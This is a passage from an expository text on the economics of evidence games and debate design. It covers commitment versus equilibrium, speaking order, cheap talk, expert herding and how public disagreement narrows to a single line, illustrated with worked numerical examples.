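The second condition matters in a variant of the professor's case. Suppose 20% of professors have only an acceptance letter and deserve 102, 5% have both an acceptance and a rejection and deserve 42, and the rest are as before. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60. If a professor showed an acceptance letter, the dean would assume they were hiding a rejection and pay them less than 60. This satisfies the usual definition of a sequential equilibrium, but the dean's suspicion is hard to justify, because four out of five professors with an acceptance letter have nothing to hide. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, the dean would take an unexpected acceptance letter to be the whole truth and pay 102, so professors would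 start showing them. The dean then pays 90 for an acceptance letter and 50 for no evidence, and the average squared error falls from 594 to 294.

Hart and colleagues prove that all truth-leaning equilibria of an evidence game give the same rewards, and that these are also the rewards under the best binding policy. Their proof generalises the dean's problem. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, people pretend only to be someone who deserves more than they do. To separate the pretender from the person they imitate, the judge would have to pay the pretender more, which is the wrong way round. The theorem requires that:

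- the informed party always wants a higher reward;
- they can show everything they have;
- if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C;
- whatever the judge believes, the judge's expected payoff rises to a single peak as the reward increases and then falls;
- the judge doesn't use lotteries.

Having a single peak is a weaker requirement than concavity, but Sher's result doesn't need the informed party to be able to show everything.

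Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to silence. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's refusal to provide information against them. The court in effect commits itself to ignoring an inference it would otherwise draw. Under the theorem such a commitment can't improve accuracy, so Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw the inference. English courts have had more freedom to do so since 1994, when a new law made it risky for defendants to rely in court on something they had not mentioned under questioning. Hart and colleagues treat accuracy as the only aim, although a right to silence might also protect suspects from pressure. Letting courts draw the inference also means that people with nothing to show will suffer for those who are hiding something, like the professor who deserves 60 and gets 50.

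### When there is no time for the whole truth

A limit on arguments breaks the requirement that people can show everything they have. Lipman gives the example of a musician who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece, and so can prove only one of the two skills. Economists call evidence *normal* if the informed party can always present all of it. The tenant's photographs are not normal evidence, because a tenant with three clean rooms can't show all three.

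In an example from Hart and colleagues, three people are equally likely to appear before the judge, and they deserve 0, 2 and 4. On one reading, the person who deserves 0 has only document A, the person who deserves 2 has only document B, and the person who deserves 4 has both but can show only one. The best binding policy is to award 0 for A and 3 for B. The person who deserves 4 then shows B, and the average squared error is 2/3.

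One equilibrium gives the same result, but in another the person who deserves 4 shows A. The people who show each document then deserve 2 on average, so the judge pays 2 for either and nobody gains by switching. The average squared error is 8/3, four times as high as in the first equilibrium. A preference for the whole truth can't rule out the second equilibrium, because neither document is the whole truth.

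The five-room debate has the same difficulty. Truth-leaning gives the tenant no reason to show one clean room rather than another, so it provides no way to choose between the equilibrium with three mistakes and those with seven or fifteen.

### Several parties with separate facts

Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the theory to any number of informed parties. In one of their examples, a dean has one post to give to a department, and each department knows how good its own candidate is.

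Suppose history's candidate is like the professor above: half the time there is no evidence and the candidate is worth 60, and otherwise the candidate is worth 90 or 30 and history can prove which. The corresponding values for physics are 50, 80 and 20. Departments with bad evidence hide it, so if neither proves anything, the dean values history's candidate at 50 and physics' at 40. History therefore gets the post unless physics proves its candidate is worth 80 and history can't prove its own is worth 90. Ben-Porath and colleagues call a department in history's position the *favoured agent*. They show that this is the best rule the dean could commit to, and that the dean would follow it even without commitment.

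The rule is *robust*, meaning that each department's best strategy stays the same whatever the other one knows or does. Suppose physics can prove that its candidate is worth 80. If history proves 90, physics loses whether or not it shows its evidence. Otherwise, physics wins the post by showing it. Physics should therefore always show its evidence, even if it knows nothing about history. The order of speaking also makes no difference.

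In this setting, the dean loses no accuracy by using this simple rule instead of one designed around what each department believes about the other. A department can influence the decision only through the dean's estimate of its own candidate. The other department's evidence affects how much a higher estimate helps, but a higher estimate never hurts the department.

The theorem also covers cases where some people want the opposite of what others want. For example, a manager may have to assign a task that some employees want and others hope to avoid, without knowing which are which. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this *simple type dependence*, meaning that two possible versions of the same person have either identical preferences, including their strength, or exactly opposite ones. If two opposite versions get different outcomes and each prefers its own, the judge can ask the person which one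 they are. If each prefers the other's outcome, each must have evidence that the other lacks, or one would have passed as the other. In both cases, the judge can tell them apart without a binding rule.

The tenant and the landlord satisfy this condition, since each wants to win in every state. But they don't satisfy two other assumptions Ben-Porath and colleagues make, that evidence is normal and that each party knows separate facts. Under the second assumption, learning about history's candidate reveals nothing about physics'. In the five-room dispute, both parties know the same five rooms. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that when the parties' information is related, the judge does best to use one party's report to keep another honest.

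A rebuttal does that, but the result is then no longer robust, because the tenant's best opening depends on which replies the landlord has.

### Rules that survive a small change

The concavity argument is incomplete because people who were indifferent about what to show can change their choice after even a slight change in the rule. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives a condition that completes the argument.

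Hancart proves that the judge gains nothing from committing to a rule in advance when a property called *stable preferred strategies* holds. The property concerns small changes to the best rule the judge could announce. After any such change, at least one of the informed party's best responses to the changed rule must still give the judge the maximum payoff under the original rule. In symbols, let α\* be the best rule, V\* the judge's payoff from announcing it, C(α) the set of best responses to a rule α, and v(α, σ) the judge's payoff when the judge uses rule α and the informed party responds with σ. For every rule α close enough to α\*, some σ in C(α) must satisfy v(α\*, σ) = V\*.

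The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to find a rule and a response that are each best against the other, at least among rules close to α\*. Because the judge's payoff is concave in the rule, if no nearby rule does better, no distant rule does either. The fixed point may require indifferent people to divide their choices in particular proportions, just as the pretenders in the previous section had to talk like hawks half the time.

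Sequential debate satisfies Hancart's condition, although it falls outside the theorem for several parties. A persuasion rule consists of 20 numbers, each giving the tenant's probability of winning after a particular combination of photographs. Under the best rule, every number is 0 or 1. Suppose all of them change slightly. If the tenant had an unanswerable opening, using it still wins almost every time, so the tenant still chooses an opening of that kind. If the landlord had a successful reply to every opening, the landlord still has one that almost always works. So in each of the 32 states, if the original rule were applied to the arguments the parties choose under the changed rule, the winner would be the same as before.

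This argument also works only if the 3-mistake rule is the best even among rules that involve chance, which it is. Any set of 20 probabilities can be turned into a fixed rule by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and letting the tenant win wherever the probability is at least that high. Each fixed rule made this way has at least 3 mistakes. In a sequential debate, the tenant's chance of winning in each state under the original rule equals the share of draws in which the tenant would win, so the original rule makes at least 3 mistakes on average.

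Hancart's theorem thus gives a general reason why the judge in the five-room debate doesn't need to commit to a decision rule in advance. But it covers only combinations of photographs that actually appear, so the judge's response to unexpected replies still has to be checked separately. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the good equilibrium is the only one.

### When people differ in more than direction

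A judge can gain from committing to a rule when different kinds of people want different things. Hart and colleagues change the professor's case so that half of professors have no evidence and deserve a salary of 60. The other half have a rejection letter and deserve 30. Those with a letter now want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties.

Without commitment, professors with a rejection letter hide it, and the dean pays everyone 45. With commitment, the dean can offer 30 for a rejection letter and 75 for no evidence. Professors with a letter then reveal it, because 30 is closer than 75 to their ideal salary of 50. The dean now errs by 15 for half of the professors instead of all of them. But this works only if the dean is bound to pay 75. Otherwise, the dean would pay only 60 when shown no evidence, and professors with a letter would hide it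 again.

Hancart has a subtler counterexample, in which everyone wants more but people differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose a funder can give an applicant a small, medium or large grant. With one choice of Hancart's parameters, 40% of applicants are strong and have nothing to show. The other 60% are weak and have a bad report that they can show or hide. The payoffs are:

| | Small grant | Medium grant | Large grant |
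|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weak applicant | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Funder, if the applicant is strong | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Funder, if the applicant is weak | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Without commitment, a funder who sees a bad report gives a small grant. Weak applicants are willing to show the report only if they would get a small grant anyway, so the report can't affect the decision and the funder has to treat everyone alike. Giving everyone a medium grant yields 40% × 4 − 60% × 0.1 = 1.54, while giving everyone a small grant or everyone a large one would yield 1.40.

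If the funder can commit to a rule in advance, it can promise a medium grant to anyone who shows a bad report and give everyone else a lottery with a 70% chance of a large grant and a 30% chance of a small one. Weak applicants value the lottery at 0.7, the same as a medium grant, so they are willing to show the report. Strong applicants have no bad report to show and get the lottery, which gives the funder 70% × 5 + 30% × 2 = 4.1 instead of 4. The funder's average payoff rises to 40% × 4.1 − 60% × 0.1 = 1.58.

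The funder would want to break both promises. Someone who shows a bad report is certainly weak, so the funder would rather give a small grant. Someone who shows no bad report is certainly strong, so the funder would rather give a large grant than hold the lottery.

This example doesn't satisfy simple type dependence. A strong applicant values a medium grant as much as a 50% chance of a large one and a 50% chance of a small one, while a weak applicant would need a 70% chance of the large one. The funder uses this difference to tell them apart. The example also fails Hancart's condition, because weak applicants are exactly indifferent between hiding their reports and showing them. If the lottery becomes even slightly more attractive, they all hide their reports, and the funder's payoff drops at once from 1.58 to about 1.40.

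The judge gains only about 3% from commitment in this case, but this proves that the theorem of Ben-Porath and colleagues doesn't extend to every case in which all the parties want more.

### People who dislike hiding evidence

In *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, Osun and Ozbay (2025) tested the theory in a laboratory with a simple evidence game. They compared people who set the other person's pay after seeing the evidence with people who could commit to a pay scheme before seeing it.

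Osun and Ozbay found in an experiment that commitment raised the informed person's pay and made the other person's evaluation more accurate, though in theory it should have made no difference. They attribute this to *lying aversion*, meaning that some people reveal bad evidence even when it lowers their reward. Someone who sets the pay in advance can take advantage of that.

For example, suppose that, with the original numbers, hiding a rejection letter feels as bad to the professor as losing 15 in salary. Without commitment, a professor still hides the letter, since 50 − 15 = 35 is better than the 30 from showing it. With commitment, the dean can pay 55 for no evidence and 40 for a rejection letter. Hiding the letter is then worth 55 − 15 = 40, the same as showing it, so the professor is willing to show it. The average squared error falls from 150 to 50% × 5² + 25% × 10² = 37.5.

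| Discomfort of hiding a rejection letter | Error without commitment | Best binding salaries (no evidence, rejection letter) | Error with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 50, 50 | 150 |
| 15 | 150 | 55, 40 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 60, 30 | 0 |

Commitment helps the dean only if professors mind hiding letters, but not so much that they would never do it. In that case, the dean can make honesty just attractive enough. Without commitment, the dean would go back to paying 30 for a rejection letter and 60 for no evidence, and the professor would hide the letter.

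Hart and colleagues also assume that people favour the truth only enough to break ties, but in the laboratory people seem to give up real money for it. The theorem can therefore be correct about people who care only about the reward and still predict actual behaviour poorly.

This simple model explains the gain in accuracy but not the higher pay. The average salary is 60 in every case in the table, with or without commitment. When the penalty is the squared error, a dean who paid too little on average could do better by raising every salary by the same amount. The higher pay in the experiment must therefore have another cause. The penalty for errors may be different, or people who haven't committed may be too suspicious of missing evidence and so pay too little.

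An experiment could test the explanation by separately measuring how much each participant dislikes hiding evidence and checking whether commitment helps most when that dislike is moderate. Another could vary whether participants who hide evidence have to say they have none. If people dislike lying rather than keeping quiet, they should reveal more when hiding evidence requires a false statement.

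A dean who could also hear from an informed rival would not need to commit to a rule in advance or rely on professors to be honest. Suppose a colleague wants the professor's salary kept low and has copies of any rejection letters. The colleague would show every letter that the professor hid, so the dean could safely pay 60 when nobody showed anything. All three kinds of professor would then be paid exactly what they deserve.

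## Does speaking order matter when speakers can lie or know only part of the facts?

The colleague can help the dean only because neither side can forge a letter and the colleague has copies of the bad ones. The five-room debate similarly assumes that every photograph is genuine and that both parties know every room. Speaking order still matters in most models that drop one of these assumptions, but the best order varies.

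### Claims that nobody can prove

Suppose a judge has to set damages, and the true amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The plaintiff and the defendant both know this amount, but neither can prove anything. Their aims are more moderate than those of the tenant and the landlord. The plaintiff wants an award 10 above the true amount, the defendant wants one 10 below it, and each is less happy the further the award is from their target.

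In the standard model of cheap talk (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), if only the plaintiff speaks, the judge can learn at most whether the amount is above or below 30, and awards 65 if it is above and 15 if it is below. A plaintiff who is owed exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both awards. Any finer division would lead the plaintiff to exaggerate.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, find that hearing a second expert after the first always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, the listener can't learn the whole truth when each expert speaks only once.

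In the damages case, suppose the judge always learned the truth. When the true amount is 10, the plaintiff's opening must then lead to an award of 10 whatever the defendant replies, because the defendant wants to pay 0 and would use any reply that lowered the award. But then a plaintiff who is owed only 5 can open the same way and get 10, so the judge would not always learn the truth.

The problem arises at the bottom of the range, because the judge can let the defendant cut the award by 20 after a larger claim but not after a claim of 10. If the claim was honest, the cut moves the award from 10 above the defendant's target to 10 below it, so the defendant gains nothing. If the plaintiff exaggerated, the defendant prefers the cut.

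Krishna and Morgan show that the listener can learn everything if the debate also allows a rebuttal. In the damages case, the following rules work:

1. The plaintiff names an amount. If the defendant accepts it, the judge awards it.
2. If the amount is more than 50, the defendant can instead name a figure at least 20 lower, and the judge awards that.
3. If the amount is 50 or less, the defendant can instead name any lower figure. The plaintiff then either concedes and gets the defendant's figure, or insists and gets 20 more than the original claim.

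Suppose the true amount is 10 and the plaintiff claims 10. If the defendant says 5, the plaintiff can choose between 5 and 30. The plaintiff would like 20, which is closer to 30 than to 5, so they choose 30. The defendant therefore does better to accept the claim of 10.

Now suppose the true amount is 5 and the plaintiff again claims 10. The defendant says 2. This plaintiff would like 15, which is closer to 2 than to 30, so they concede. Exaggerating has reduced the award from 5 to 2.

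The same reasoning applies to any claim of 50 or less. An honest plaintiff who insists gets 10 more than they would like, which they prefer to conceding to a figure below the truth. A plaintiff who has exaggerated would overshoot by more than 10 by insisting, so they will concede to the true amount or slightly less. Claiming too little doesn't help, because the award then never exceeds the true amount. The plaintiff therefore tells the truth and the defendant accepts it.

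The rebuttal is never used in equilibrium, but the threat of it keeps the defendant from disputing honest claims. The threat works only if the judge would award 30 to a plaintiff who claimed 10 and then insisted. In equilibrium, the judge can believe that such a plaintiff is really owed 30, since nobody was expected to insist, but that is an odd belief. A judge bound by the rules wouldn't need it. The rules also depend on the plaintiff having moderate aims, because a plaintiff who always wanted as much as possible would always insist.

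Alternatively, the two sides could name the amount at the same time. If the plaintiff says 15 and the defendant says 5, the judge awards 25. If the truth is 5, the plaintiff wanted 15, and 25 is no closer to that than 5 is. If the truth is 15, the defendant wanted 5, and 25 is further from that than 15 is. (Near the top of the range, the judge can go below both figures instead.) So both sides can tell the truth without a rebuttal. Li and Norman (2021) note in *Sequential persuasion* that cheap-talk models generally need weaker conditions for full revelation when the speakers move at the same time. But if two honest parties had even slightly different estimates, the judge would make an award that both knew was wrong.

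### Advisers who each know a little

Austen-Smith (1993), in *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, studies a legislature that can refer a bill to two specialist committees, either together or one after the other. The committees have their own policy preferences, and the legislature can ignore their proposals, so the proposals are cheap talk. Blanchenay's slides summarise the result as favouring sequential advice, which supports more informative equilibria.

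For example, suppose the success rate of a medical treatment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Advisers A and B have each seen one patient, who either recovered or did not. If the legislature learns one patient's outcome, its best estimate of the success rate is 33% or 67%. If it learns both, its best estimate is 25%, 50% or 75%. B wants the estimate to be accurate, while A wants it to be 15 percentage points too high.

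If both report at once, A can raise the estimate 25 points by falsely reporting a recovery. A would rather have an estimate 10 points above their target than 15 below it, so they report a recovery whatever they saw, and so the legislature learns only from B.

Now suppose A speaks first, and the legislature consults B only if A reports a failure. If A falsely reports a recovery, the estimate rises to 67%, about 18 points above A's target. The legislature also doesn't hear B's evidence, which would have made the estimate more accurate. A therefore reports honestly. The legislature gets both pieces of evidence half the time and one piece otherwise, so its average squared error is an eighth lower than with B alone.

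After A reports a recovery, the legislature would still like to hear from B. But if it consulted B, A would go back to exaggerating. So the procedure works only if the legislature can't consult B at that point, or if everyone expects B to say nothing useful.

*Deliberation and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2002) cites Austen-Smith's work among examples where speaking order matters a great deal. The same procedure isn't always best. *Advice from Multiple Experts* (2011) finds that sequential advice is better than simultaneous advice for some combinations of preferences.

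### Hard evidence without a limit

If the tenant and the landlord can show as many photographs as they like, the order no longer matters. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when competition between informed parties is enough to protect a fairly unsophisticated listener. Suppose the judge takes photographs at face value and sides with whoever shows more rooms. A tenant who spoke alone would win by showing one clean room. If the landlord also speaks, each side shows every room that helps it, so the judge sees all five.

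The general condition is that whenever the listener is about to make a wrong decision, some informed party prefers the right one and can provide the missing evidence. The listener then doesn't need to know what each party wants or be suspicious when a party stays silent. But this depends on the parties having the evidence.

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers opposed parties who may know only part of the facts and can't prove what they don't know. When the evidence leaves the matter open, the listener should rule against the side that was more likely to have evidence. For example, suppose the dispute is about one room, which is equally likely to be clean or dirty. The tenant has a photograph of it with probability 80%, and the landlord with probability 40%. If neither shows one, then either the room was clean and the tenant had no photograph, or it was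 dirty and the landlord had none. The probability that it was clean is

20% / (20% + 60%) = 25%.

The judge should therefore put the burden of proof on the tenant, which leads to a wrong decision in 10% of all cases, compared with 30% if the burden is on the landlord. Speaking order again makes no difference, because each side shows a helpful photograph whenever it has one.

Order matters more when the informed parties would all rather hide the same information. Suppose two officials can both prove that an embarrassing failure happened. If they report at the same time and each expects the other to disclose it, neither loses anything by disclosing it too. If they report in turn, the first can stay silent, and the second, seeing this, can do the same. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, show more generally that full disclosure is possible when parties report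 simultaneously but usually not when they report in turn.

However, Hu and Sobel give a reason to doubt that the officials would disclose anything when reporting at the same time. An official never does worse by staying silent than by disclosing, and does better if the other also stays silent. Hu and Sobel repeatedly remove strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another, and find that only the equilibrium the informed parties like best remains.

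### Experts who want to look able

Many advisers care more about their reputation than about the decision. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, model experts who each have one piece of evidence for or against a proposal and can't prove what it is. Everyone knows how reliable each expert's evidence tends to be. Once the truth comes out, people judge the experts by whether they were right, so each says whatever seems most likely to prove correct.

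Suppose the earlier speakers have convinced everyone that the proposal has an 80% chance of being good. The next expert has negative evidence, and their evidence is right 70% of the time. This expert should still think the proposal has a 63% chance of being good, so they endorse it, and nobody else learns about the negative evidence. An expert is *herding* if they would give the same opinion whatever their evidence showed. In this model, an expert whose evidence is right with probability r herds whenever the current probability that the proposal is good is above r or below 1 − r.

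One traditional remedy is to let the least senior people speak first. In the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases. At the US Supreme Court, by contrast, the chief justice customarily speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that speaking in order of increasing expertise isn't always best. Suppose the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and four experts have evidence of these strengths:

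| Expert | Probability that the evidence is right | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 5 to 3 |
| B | 64.3% | 9 to 5 |
| C | 73.5% | 25 to 9 |
| D | 83.3% | 5 to 1 |

One combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds. If A, B and C have evidence for the proposal and D has evidence against it, the odds are 5 to 3 that the proposal is good.

In the order A, B, C, D, the first two endorsements bring the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the proposal. C's evidence is slightly too weak to outweigh those odds, so C would endorse the proposal whatever the evidence showed, and the listener learns nothing from the endorsement. D's objection then lowers the odds to 3 to 5, and the listener wrongly rejects the proposal. In the order A, B, D, C, the odds are already 3 to 5 when C speaks. C's endorsement now depends on C's evidence, so it raises the odds to 5 to 3.

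With the first order, the listener decides correctly 83.3% of the time, no more often than by listening to D alone. With the second, the listener decides correctly 85.3% of the time, the best possible with this evidence. Simultaneous reports do equally well here because speakers who haven't heard each other can't herd.

With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order can reveal all the useful evidence. Suppose five experts each have evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first two agree, the other three repeat their opinion, even if all three have evidence against it. The decision is right 81.9% of the time when they speak in turn, compared with 83.7% when they report simultaneously. This assumes that an expert whose evidence exactly balances what others have said reports it honestly. Making one expert more reliable can even make decisions worse, because others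 may repeat that expert's opinion instead of reporting their own evidence.

Simultaneous reporting loses its advantage if people start with a strong opinion. Suppose a proposal has a 75% chance of being good, and two experts have evidence that is right 70% and 80% of the time. If the weaker expert speaks first or at the same time as the other, they herd, endorsing the proposal whatever their evidence shows. The listener can then only follow the stronger expert and is right 80% of the time. If the stronger expert speaks first and objects, the chance that the proposal is good falls to 43%, and the weaker expert can then give an honest opinion. With this order, the listener is right 84.5% of the time, so the more able expert should speak first.

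Taking turns can also help when experts know how able they are. Contradicting the previous speaker risks looking foolish, so an expert who does it is more likely to have strong evidence. In an example with two equally reputable experts, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that a second opinion is useless to the listener if both speak at the same time but valuable if the second expert hears the first before speaking.

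A stake in the decision can also make speakers more informative. Once a discussion has become one-sided, neutral experts follow the prevailing view, but someone with an interest in the unpopular side may still argue for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the Speaker of the British House of Commons tries to call members from alternate sides. But someone who is too biased is less informative, because they would make the same argument whatever their evidence.

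### Paying for the listener's attention

In the bidding model from *When do simple policies win?* (Levy and Razin, 2010), the simple option always wins when the sides bid for the listener's attention in turn. When they bid for both slots at once and the cost of entering is tiny, it wins three times out of four. The side with the complicated option, which needs both slots, stays out half the time. The other half of the time, it bids the same amount on each slot while its rival bids on one slot chosen at random, and each side is equally likely to win. On average, the two sides together spend half of what winning is worth to one of them. Bidding in turn avoids almost all of this spending because the side with the complicated option stays out.

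The result can reverse when time is less scarce. Blanchenay describes a case with more than three slots, where the listener can understand both options and, after understanding them, usually prefers the complicated one. If that preference is strong enough, the complicated option wins more often than the simple one, and more often in sequential than in simultaneous debate. The published version (2011) finds that simple policies keep their advantage even when both sides have time to present their full case. The advantage shrinks only when there are many slots and the listener finds complicated policies much more persuasive.

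### Speakers who choose what to find out

Debaters may start without knowing the facts and choose what to investigate. Li and Norman give the example of a lawsuit over whether Harvard discriminates against Asian-American applicants. Each side hired an economist to analyse the same admissions data. The economists used different statistical models, reached very different conclusions and published rebuttals of each other's reports.

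In Li and Norman's model, each speaker can produce a study of any precision, from one that reveals nothing to one that settles the question. Nobody can hide the results, and the listener can take in an unlimited amount of information. Speakers who take turns see the earlier studies before designing their own.

The order wouldn't matter if the tenant and the landlord were in this position. Whenever the judge was still unsure, one of them would be about to lose and would prefer a study that settled the question, because it would give them some chance of winning. Li and Norman prove that if someone prefers full revelation at each of the relevant points of doubt, every equilibrium reveals everything, whoever speaks first.

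Speaking order can matter if the speakers' interests are only partly opposed. In one of Li and Norman's examples, the listener chooses among four decisions based on how likely a claim seems. The listener initially thinks the claim is 75% likely to be true. If no one else spoke, Speaker 1 would produce a study that leaves the listener at 50% half the time and certain that the claim is true the other half.

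If speaker 2 goes last, speaker 1 can't leave the listener at 50%, because speaker 2 would then produce another study that moves the listener to either 0 or 67%. Speaker 1 therefore prefers a less informative study that speaker 2 won't follow with another. That study leaves the listener at 67% three quarters of the time and certain only a quarter of the time, so the listener learns less than if speaker 1 were the only speaker.

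If speaker 1 goes last instead, the listener learns everything. Speaker 2 would like to stop at 67%, but knows that speaker 1 would then produce another study with a result that speaker 2 likes even less, so speaker 2 does best by settling the question immediately.

Li and Norman show that, for almost all preferences, sequential debate never reveals more than simultaneous debate. An early speaker may hold back a study because of how later speakers would respond to the result. Simultaneous speakers can't influence each other this way, so anyone who wants the listener to know more provides the information. This finding assumes that speakers don't randomise and can base their studies on the same data as their rivals. If their studies have to be independent, sequential debate can reveal more.

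Rebuttals add little in this model. A speaker who can already reply later gains nothing from an extra earlier turn, unless it lets them open the debate. Li and Norman suggest that courts allow several rounds of argument because the parties can convey only a limited amount in one argument, or because they know different things.

### Why the rankings differ

| Situation | Which order serves the listener better |
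|---|---|
| One photograph each, both sides want to win | Taking turns |
| Both sides know everything, can lie, and have moderate opposite biases | Simultaneous claims, or taking turns with a rebuttal |
| Advisers know different things and can lie | Taking turns, in some cases |
| Opposed sides can show all the hard evidence they have | No difference |
| Both speakers would rather hide the same facts | Simultaneous disclosure, if it leads them to disclose anything |
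| Experts want to look able and the question is open | Simultaneous reports, or the right sequence |
| Experts want to look able and one answer already seems likely | Taking turns, sometimes with the ablest first |
| Speakers can produce any study they like | Usually simultaneous studies, but no difference if both simply want to win |

These results differ mainly because second speakers use what they hear in different ways. In the five-room debate, the landlord can show only one room, so they need to hear the tenant's opening to know which room would defeat it. A landlord who could show every dirty room wouldn't need to hear the tenant first. Experts who care about their reputations may use what they hear to work out which opinion is safest, and officials who share a secret may use it to check that the other has kept quiet.

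The first speaker also adapts to what the second is likely to do. A plaintiff exaggerates less if the defendant can answer effectively. A speaker who commissions a study may choose a less informative one so that the opponent doesn't respond with another study. A judge choosing the speaking order therefore needs to know whether the second speaker would gain by correcting a false impression, and whether they could do so in the time available.

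## Why might public debate end with disagreement along a single line?

Many public debates have no judge, and the participants try to change each other's minds. Spector (2000), in *Rational Debate and One-Dimensional Conflict*, studies a large population that has to make a collective decision with several dimensions, such as a budget. Everyone wants the same things but has different beliefs about what each decision would lead to, and they discuss the decision repeatedly in public. Spector shows that, under certain assumptions, their disagreement eventually either vanishes or falls along a single line, in which case they stop communicating.

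According to Spector, people who disagree can still believe each other on some questions. When a disagreement has several dimensions, people can speak credibly about directions at right angles to the conflict. Spector suggests that this may be related to the shape of political conflict in many countries.

Glazer and Rubinstein describe Spector's model as a game in stages between two parties whose positions are points in space. At each stage, one party receives a signal about the truth and decides whether to disclose it. The other party considers the first party's motives when evaluating the evidence. The positions stop changing when neither party's evidence can persuade the other. Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) instead describes the messages as cheap talk, which would mean that people can lie as well as stay silent.

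Rational people may keep disagreeing if they don't trust each other's reports, because they won't all end up with the same evidence. *Change My View?* (2026) cites two classic theorems that can make lasting disagreement seem impossible. Aumann (1976) proved that if two rational people start with the same beliefs, and their current estimates of some probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Blackwell and Dubins (1962) proved that people who start with different beliefs will converge if neither is dogmatic and both see the same endless stream of evidence.

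### Why people with the same aims hide evidence

People who want the same things can still have a reason to mislead each other. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) show that an adviser withholds some information from a decision maker who has the same preferences but different initial beliefs.

For example, suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that a drug works, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Anna privately sees the result of a trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the result is negative, her estimate falls to 50%. Telling Ben would lower his from 20% to 6%, which Anna thinks is further from the right figure, so she would rather say nothing. If the result is positive, her estimate rises to 94% and telling Ben would raise his to 50%, so she tells him. Ben can work this out, so he will be suspicious if Anna has seen a trial and doesn't mention the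 result.

Both would have welcomed a public trial. Before seeing the result, Anna expects it to raise Ben's estimate to 36% on average, and Ben expects it to lower Anna's to 64% on average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove a general version of this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better information to bring the other closer to their own initial view.

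### Three groups and a flood budget

This example shows how disagreement can shrink to a single line. It is much simpler than a full model of public debate, and its assumptions differ from Spector's.

A town has to decide how much to spend on flood walls and how much on drains. Everyone wants to minimise flood damage, but three equally large groups disagree about what would work. The council spends the average of what people think best.

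| | Walls (£ million) | Drains (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 1 |
| Group B | 8 | 3 |
| Group C | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

From time to time, someone finds a study that estimates the right amount to spend on walls or on drains. They can tell everyone the figure, but nobody can check it. People give a study they believe as much weight as their initial opinion, so the first one they believe moves their position halfway to its figure. Speakers want the council to spend what they now think best, and they don't plan further ahead.

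Suppose a member of group C has a study that recommends 7 for walls. If they report it honestly, the three groups move to 4.5, 7.5 and 6, and the average becomes 6. The speaker now thinks 6 is best too, so a lie could only move the decision away from what they want. The other groups can therefore believe group C about walls.

On drains, by contrast, the same person has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose they have a study that recommends 6, which lowers their own view from 8 to 7. An honest report would move the average only from 4 to 5. If they claimed the study recommended 10, and people believed it, the average would be 7, which is what they want. If listeners learned to subtract 4 from group C's figures, group C would add another 4. Vague claims might still convey something, as with the plaintiff in the previous section who could credibly say only whether the damages were above 30. But if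 everyone ignores figures from people with a reason to distort them, nobody learns anything about drains from group C.

Groups A and B have reasons to distort figures about walls, so only group C's studies count on that subject. These studies still narrow the gap between A and B on walls from 6 to 3 after one study, to 2 after two, and eventually to almost nothing. The groups then agree about walls but still want 1, 3 and 8 for drains. Everyone now has a reason to distort figures about drains, so the discussion stops, no matter how many studies of drains people still have.

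The speaking order determines what the town is left arguing about, so the result would be different if group A did all the early talking. Group A wants to spend 3 less than average on both walls and drains, so it has no stake in the difference between the two amounts. Its members can therefore credibly report studies of how much more the walls should get. If these studies establish that the right difference is 1 but don't establish the right total, the groups end up at (2, 1), (6, 5) and (7, 6). They then agree on the difference and disagree about the total.

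The disagreement could also vanish. If a study of drains were strong enough to outweigh everyone's initial opinion, the speaker and the council would both accept its figure, and the speaker would have no reason to lie. This works only if listeners know that the study is that strong, since people with weak studies would want to pass them off as conclusive.

The illustration needs three groups because two points always lie on a line. It also shows why extra dimensions can help, because if the town were deciding only about drains, no group could say anything the others would believe. *Continuous opinion dynamics of multidimensional allocation problems under bounded confidence* (2007) also finds that extra dimensions can help, in simulations where people divide a budget and average their opinions only with those who already think much as they do. A majority is more likely to reach consensus when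 there are more than two things to spend money on, although each further option helps less. The simulated people don't lie or suspect anyone of lying, so the simulations don't test Spector's mechanism.

### What silence means to a judge

The judge in the five-room dispute needed only more time. The flood debate has no time limit, but another year of discussion would change nothing, because people don't believe each other about drains. The town would benefit more from a way to check a study than from further debate.

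Even if checking stopped people from inventing figures, group C could still hide studies that recommended spending little on drains. The other groups would show those studies if they had them, but a study that only group C had seen might stay hidden.

A judge in this debate should therefore be careful about what to infer from silence. The landlord's failure to show a dirty kitchen was an admission because a landlord with that photograph would have used it to win. But when nobody can prove anything, a group with plenty of evidence may stop talking about drains because there is no point in speaking.

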